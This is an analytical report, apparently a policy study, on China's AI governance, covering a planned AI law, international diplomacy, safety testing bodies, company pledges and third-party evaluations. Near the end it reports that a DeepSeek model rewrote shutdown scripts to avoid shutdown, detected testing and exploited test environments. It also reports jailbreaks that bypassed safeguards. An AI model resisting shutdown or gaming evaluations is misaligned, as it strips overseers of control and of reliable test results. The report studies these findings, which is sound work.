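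Beyond the basic law, Zhou also proposes a "safety valve" for extreme cases. It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. This power would cover systems still in the laboratory, which the filing rules do not. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law, so his proposal shows what some senior scholars want rather than what the government intends.

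After the State Council put a comprehensive AI law back on its agenda in May 2026, the NDRC gave the fullest public account of the plans so far. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's entire life cycle. The November reports of wide-ranging Chinese safety standards stem from this press conference, which was held by the NDRC, not the National People's Congress.

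The full answer, which appears in National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), addresses both safety and the burden of regulation on companies. Wang wants companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. The NDRC also plans reasonable transition periods for new rules, help with compliance and lower compliance costs. It will support regulatory sandboxes, with procedures for entering and leaving them, and agencies should recognise each other's checks. Officials will review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit.

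Wang gave no date for the law or the standards and did not say which dangers the standards would cover. The announcement is a commitment to write rules, and companies cannot yet tell whether those rules will be stricter. The emphasis on compliance costs suggests some burdens could ease, especially for companies that now answer to several agencies.

Earlier plans for standards were more specific about frontier risk. The TC260 plan of January 2025 mapped 24 current and future standards, and the committee intended to write others on loss of control, alignment and the safety of agents. One proposal was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone was drafting it. In March 2025, MIIT's standards committee drafted its own plan, which included risk classification and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings). It aimed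 to finish the standards in two to three years, so most would be due in 2027 or 2028.

China also promotes its standards abroad. It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 concern particular applications such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover general subjects, including data governance and security. China and several other countries have also developed a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Chinese regulators already police most of these risks at home.

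### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sent increasingly senior officials to speak about AI abroad. A vice minister attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went to the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, and China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Chinese institutions used the occasion to launch CnAISDA, their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

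The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the largest Chinese initiative so far. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened, and China's legislature ratified it in November. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai and mainly offers developing countries training and access to computing power and data. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN.

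Little of this concerns frontier risk. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. A more favorable reading is that WAICO does much the same work as a fund proposed by the UN secretary-general, and that the two could cooperate. Graylin thinks Schaefer's reading is right about China's intentions, but that the favorable one accurately describes WAICO's actual work. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status at WAICO instead of boycotting it.

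Chinese officials describe their approach as open to everyone. Three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. China News Service reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected closed, exclusive blocs. Beijing uses the same argument to call for cooperation on safety and for access to foreign chips.

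### Talks with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The first round took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks were part of the regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

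Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Washington summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. In a fact sheet published that night, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House reported that the two governments had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

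China confirmed both points the next day, but its text differs slightly from the White House's. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next round "by November 2026" and China as expecting it "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

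In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both subjects go well beyond what China requires of its own developers. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Without an agreed threshold, if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials would have to decide for themselves whether this counted as an incident, and they would have an obvious reason to say no.

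Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their speeches, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent nevertheless announced an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from him. The first covers "any military decisions", while the second rules out only a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that picks a single target might therefore break the first version but not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement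 would work.

### The calls for a slowdown

Beijing was much less receptive when American developers asked for restraint. In September 2026, several of them renewed calls to slow frontier AI development, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Lee notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

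China had reasons to refuse a joint slowdown. Its developers were still somewhat behind the leading American ones, so a slowdown could have preserved the American lead. The United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the companies proposing the slowdown had supported such restrictions or stood to gain from them. Officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect a commercial motive even if they believed the risks were real.

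The refusal also fits Lee's account of the Chinese debate, in which the main tension is between the speed of adoption and the Party's control over information and society. Americans mostly argue about how to balance the speed of model development against their ability to test the models. Chen's essay is an example of the Chinese debate, since the minister wanted more monitoring and domestic technology but did not ask anyone to slow down.

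Beijing accepted some of what Amodei wanted. He told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and could then build a global alert system and ways to verify each other's promises. The China-US incident channel resembles a small version of that alert system. China has been willing to exchange warnings about dangerous AI, a small concession, but has not agreed to limits on development or to outside verification.

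Chinese officials have also used recent incidents to support their position. At the November press conference, Wang said that a Chinese model had helped respond to an international AI emergency, and that this proved no company or country could handle AI safety alone, according to Sina Finance. Wang probably meant the attack on Hugging Face. The company's head, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help with the defence, so his team used an open Chinese one. The story is equally useful for arguing that warnings should be shared and for promoting Chinese models.

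### Concern or diplomatic positioning

Several facts suggest that the leaders' concern is real. Most of the statements before July 2026 were addressed to Chinese officials, and the government put AI into its emergency plan, which few foreigners read. Xi also raised loss of control at a Politburo session six months before he mentioned it to an international audience.

Other facts suggest that these statements are positioning. Xi gave his clearest warning the day after China founded an organisation that competes for influence over AI governance. Roytburg noticed that Xi's words at the White House nearly matched those used by speakers at the Security Council a day earlier. The Five-Year Plan, which influences Chinese officials more than any speech in Shanghai, lists no catastrophic danger among its examples.

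The timing of Xi's remarks about loss of control does not show whether they reflect concern or a wish to look responsible. Lu attributes the change in tone to China's progress, since officials could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. But a country near the frontier has more to fear from its own models and also more to gain from looking responsible, so either motive would lead Xi to raise the subject at about this time.

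The most plausible reading is that China's leaders are concerned about frontier risk but rank it below growth, political control and competition with the United States. On this reading, diplomacy influences when and how forcefully they speak about it. More speeches would do little to test this, because leaders give up almost nothing by making them.

A decision that hurts a Chinese company would be better evidence. Regulators could, for example, delay a leading model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, but Arcesati points out that such limits could equally serve to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If the concern were dangerous capabilities, the limits should apply inside China too.

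The planned AI law and standards will also help show how seriously to take the leaders' warnings. If the standards due by 2028 include pass marks for loss of control or help with weapons, or if the law allows the State Council to suspend a dangerous project, the warnings will have changed what developers must do. If the standards cover only deepfakes, privacy and data, that would suggest the warnings were mainly meant for foreign audiences.

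The incident channel could produce the clearest evidence of whether Beijing takes frontier risk seriously. If Beijing promptly warned Washington about a dangerous failure of a Chinese model, it would be accepting embarrassment to reduce a shared risk, whereas a government interested only in its image would report only foreign failures.

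## The new safety bodies and what they can do

Someone in China would have to test a dangerous model before Beijing could hold it back or warn Washington about it. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for this work in November 2023. China's declared counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), brings together some of the country's best-known specialists but doesn't test models itself. Several of its members do, but none can stop a release.

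### How CnAISDA came about

The idea came from a small group of scientists and policy advisers, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the expert committee that called in 2021 for humans to keep control over AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly championed the association, although its website did not list her.

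This group had the British and American institutes to copy. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Party's third plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is what CnAISDA's Chinese name means.

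An international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the EU, Kenya and Singapore but not China, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish why China was not a member, but concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

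CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under MIIT, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

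The last member is surprising because it had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or represent the interests of industrial development among the safety specialists.

The government chose a network, which avoided picking one of the competing institutions over the others. Canada, France and India also spread the task over existing organisations, so the structure alone doesn't show a lack of commitment. CnAISDA's apparent lack of resources is stronger evidence of that. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

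CnAISDA's link to the government was also vague at first. Fu said it had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, head of a centre at the NDRC, did so at the World AI Conference. The confirmation fits the NDRC's unannounced role as coordinator of AI policy, but it doesn't establish which ministry CnAISDA answers to.

### What it has done since Paris

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. It set no thresholds and did not specify who should enforce them.

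In July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The session also produced an update to the companies' voluntary safety pledge.

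The latest recorded activity is a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, described in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. More than 70 people attended, including members of British and American delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks. CnAISDA said it would continue to advance research on safety evaluation and promote standards.

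However, the tests Yao described were Tsinghua's. The network itself does not test or evaluate models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the coming talks between China and the United States.

### Who tests Chinese models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the work that most resembles a Western safety institute's. In July 2025 it evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against the warning signs and red lines in a risk framework it had written with Concordia AI. The risks included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Sharing a tool makes it easier for researchers in each country to check the other's results, which also has some diplomatic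 value.

The laboratory has not kept up all its projects. Flames, its test of how well models follow human values, came out in November 2023. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found in mid-2025 that the test's public ranking still showed results from 2023. The ranking is of little use to anyone choosing or regulating a model, because developers have since replaced the models on it.

CAICT tests more regularly. It started its safety benchmark in April 2024 with help from an industry alliance, and at first included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. By early 2025, a quarterly update covered only hallucinations, and the ChinAI newsletter concluded that the scope was shrinking. ChinAI withdrew this criticism in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding that CAICT had also tested coding models in detail. In July 2025, CAICT had rated 15 models from DeepSeek,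 Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the mildest category.

CAICT rarely says which company's model did badly. For example, it reported that attacks designed to draw harmful content out of one Chinese reasoning model had become far more successful, with a 200% rise in harmful output, but did not name the model. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers from avoiding a weak product. The British institute has been more open. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July 2026 that British testers had got around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by simply repeating their request.

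For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, but the institute is not a member of the network. DigiChina dates the institute's launch to September 2024, while Asia Society dates it to February 2025 and places the institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the city of Beijing and say it appears to evaluate Chinese models.

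Zeng's institute has lately been more visible as an author of policy reports. In November 2026, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment if the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that they set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. These measures would go well beyond the CAC's current tests. Concordia AI has described the conference's organisers as close to the CAC, so the regulator will probably read the recommendations. However, the report expressly doesn't represent any country's position.

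The researchers also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against using the results to judge individual countries, but the general pattern fits China, which has set up safety bodies faster than it has assigned them work.

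### The benchmark of July 2026

MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre announced another testing project on 13 July 2026. According to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), the centre sought companies and experts to help build a standard benchmark for generative AI because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. The benchmark would combine automated stress tests with human checks to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

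The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard that companies use to prepare for filing. The centre also wants to support compliance, so it has very likely adopted the standard's list. If so, the benchmark could make the existing tests more consistent, since companies now write their own question banks. It would also add some protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. But it would have the same gap as the standard on dangerous capabilities.

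### Expertise without authority

Compared with their Western counterparts, the Chinese bodies differ most in their access to unreleased models.

| Body | Legal form | Staff and budget | Access before release | Published tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Over 100 staff and £50 million a year at its founding | By agreement with companies | Yes, including tests of Chinese models | None |
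| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | – | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Yes, but reportedly paused in June 2026 | None |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutions; terms of government backing not public | No dedicated staff or own budget as of October 2025 | None known | None of its own | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | – | No standing arrangement known | Yes, 18 models in July 2025 | None |
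| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | – | Companies register models for tests | Regular, but most companies' scores not public | None |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Under the Chinese Academy of Sciences | – | No standing arrangement known | Appears to test Chinese models | None |

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society finds that CAISI's testers work far more closely with American developers than CnAISDA does with Chinese ones, although CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with the leading laboratories. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, so that security agencies can secretly assess its hacking abilities.

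Testing models on the most dangerous subjects can require secret information. To judge whether advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, for example, a tester needs knowledge that no government publishes. The US nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Chinese technical institutes do not appear to have similar links with the security agencies and biosecurity specialists who could help them run such tests.

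However, CAISI's position is not secure either. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out the executive order.

In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models cannot decide what happens to those models, a problem Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". The US Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, but CAISI did not make that decision. In China, the CAC can keep a public service off the market by refusing its filing. This is a stronger routine power than any American agency has, but the CAC uses it mainly to control content. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new model could design a pathogen, it could publish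 the result or alert officials, but no known rule would require the CAC to act.

The most promising link between the two sides is TC260's working group on AI security, which Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and the state's information security evaluation centre. At the first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Because the CAC relies on TC260's standards for filing, the group could realistically make a laboratory's test a condition for launch.

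### Seed or front?

In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether CnAISDA was the "kernel of important things to come" or mostly talk. Its record up to July 2026 fits a body made for foreign audiences better than an emerging national institute. It launched in Paris, and eight months later its website still had no Chinese version, which would have been an easy first step towards a role at home. It describes its task as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. Its name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

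Its founders may still be sincere. Yao's warning in Shanghai about elimination came before CnAISDA existed, and several members were already testing models by then. The government's motives may differ from theirs. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed the network mainly to take part in international discussions, which it could do through the network without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers.

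The argument that CnAISDA could grow into a national institute depends on what its members could become. The third plenum's supervision system still needs someone to run evaluations, and Asia Society expects talks with Washington could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members with real authority. There are also signs that members' ideas are reaching official standards. At the July 2026 meeting, a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are, and TC260 had listed a similar assessment among its priorities in April. But because the members and TC260 are doing this work, a national institute, if China builds one, seems more likely to grow out of them than out of CnAISDA's office at Tsinghua. There would be good reason to revise this view if CnAISDA gained a director and a budget and published a test under its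 own name.

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that CnAISDA would lose even its foreign role, and that China's planned international AI organisation would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization, was established on 16 July 2026. CnAISDA held its evening meeting two days later and promised to strengthen its contacts with safety institutes abroad, so the new organisation had not replaced it by then.

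The two also have different roles. The new organisation mainly helps developing countries use AI, while CnAISDA gives foreign testers a way to reach Chinese testers. The prediction was more accurate about political attention. Xi promoted the new organisation in a keynote speech, while CnAISDA, which had run one of the conference's main sessions a year earlier, met in private.

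## What Chinese developers promise, disclose and score

None of these bodies can stop a release, so Chinese developers largely decide for themselves whether to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Most of the leading developers signed a shared safety pledge in 2024. They have published few test results. Outside tests show that their safeguards are improving but still fail under deliberate attack.

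### The pledge of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, they included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, the technology giants Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and older AI companies such as iFlytek. The companies agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout an AI system's development. They also promised to:

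- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- protect data better
- secure the software and hardware that AI runs on
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight
- research frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

Three Chinese companies have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. Signatories promise to define in advance the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level. The six Chinese promises, by contrast, would allow a company to release a model that did badly in its own tests.

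CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It referred them to two American policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to levels of capability. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation. However, CAICT wanted the answers for a collection of best practices, and the pledge has no penalties for companies that break it.

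### Red lines and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a stricter model for company policies, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Version 1.0 came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. Like TC260's Framework, it is voluntary, but it is meant for developers of frontier models and covers only severe risks.

The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen its safeguards and limit who can use the model. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. If a model crosses neither line, the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Assessors judge where a model falls by considering where it will run, who or what could cause harm with it, and what it can do.

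Suppose a developer is checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that explains textbook biology but can't solve practical laboratory problems would stay below the yellow line. A model that could help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus would probably cross that line, and the developer might screen users and block such requests. A model that could guide an amateur through every step, and that amateurs could use, would cross the red line.

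In the laboratory's July 2025 tests, none of the 18 models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

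The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds ways to reduce the risks. It follows what the laboratory's researchers call the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve at the same pace as capability, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

Large Chinese companies have been slow to publish anything similar. At least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine leading developers in July 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework, a year and a half after signing the pledge.

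### What companies publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results that it could match to specific models from Chinese developers. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes this method in a summary of a Reuters report.

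They found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result for that particular model.

These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so most can't have been flagships, and a missing safety report matters less for a small model than for a company's most powerful one. The companies may also have tested models privately. They had to test any model they filed with the CAC, but the CAC doesn't publish the assessments.

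Even with these caveats, the companies disclosed very little. At least five of the nine signed the 2024 pledge, which promised more transparency. Over the next 21 months, the nine together published results for at most 31 models. The published figures don't include an equivalent count for American developers, so they can't be used to judge how unusual this is.

### Grades on a common scale

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares developers across countries. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows four of these areas.

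| Company | Home | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
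| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI. This area covers watermarks, privacy and benchmarks of harmful output, all close to what Chinese regulators already check. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. The institute writes that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

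However, Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the most comprehensive AI law, and xAI ranked below two of the three Chinese companies. The top four developers have policies that the Chinese companies lack, but all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Publishing a policy makes such changes easier to notice but can't prevent them.

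The grades also partly measure openness. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so any safety work they keep private could not improve their grades. Z.ai answered but scored almost the same as Alibaba. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. Six of the nine companies, including all three Chinese ones, failed in existential safety, one of the six areas graded.

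The reviewers also found some good practice in China. Z.ai was more transparent than the other two and had made some preparations for responding to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and both its Qwen model team and its security team work on safety.

### How the models score

Since 2025, Concordia AI has tested models from Chinese and foreign developers on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, and others measure how safely it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. Concordia AI combines the results into a Risk Index for each area, which rises with dangerous capability and falls with better safeguards. A very capable model can therefore have a lower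 index than a weaker one that never refuses harmful requests.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first set of results, for the year up to the third quarter of 2025. Over that year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen spiked in risk early in the year, and their risk of aiding cyberattacks then fell.

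Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that by early that year safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for malware, but they have no equally reliable way to make an agent behave well when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The Chinese filing tests also reward refusals, but the platform includes foreign models too, so Chinese rules can explain only part of the pattern.

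In August 2026, after version 2.0 of the platform launched on 19 July, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The models had become more capable, but the new version's methods could also account for part of the increase, so the new numbers are not directly comparable with the 2025 series.

### One DeepSeek model in detail

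Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) contains the most detailed public results for a single Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance and could not review or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, comparing the model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

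The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences, skills with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Its knowledge of chemistry was extensive, though it covered less about hazardous compounds than that of the strongest model in the comparison.

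The fifth area, besides loss of control, was harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's new model was worse at hidden manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

The safeguards were much weaker against determined attackers. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails (extra protections around a model) restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest improvement for biological risks. This agrees with the British testers' earlier success against DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards.

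In its tests for loss of control, Concordia AI, an outside tester, found that this leading Chinese model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework lists this behaviour among the flaws of AI models.

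The shutdown figures may not reflect real use, because the model often detected that it was being tested. It may have behaved better than it otherwise would, or treated the scenario as a game with nothing at stake. Concordia AI also noticed that the model tended to search directly for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although few of these shortcuts worked.

DeepSeek's model is about as safe as comparable open-weight models, or safer, when used through a service with guardrails, but it breaks safety rules much more often without them. The problem goes beyond DeepSeek. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when an independent project compared how leading models behave as agents.

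If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after launch. By SemiAnalysis's standard, it would then be a published result, but not one available to the first users.

### State testers and coding models

CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 open-source coding models produced mostly medium risk ratings, but the detailed figures, which Concordia AI summarised, are more worrying. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to bypass their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

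These tests measured whether a model would help an attacker, but the harm also depends on what the code can do. A script that steals passwords from an unprotected computer counts as working attack code, but it is far less dangerous than a tool that can break into a bank. CAICT's figures are therefore good evidence that the models' refusals are weak, but less good evidence of a catastrophic cyber risk.

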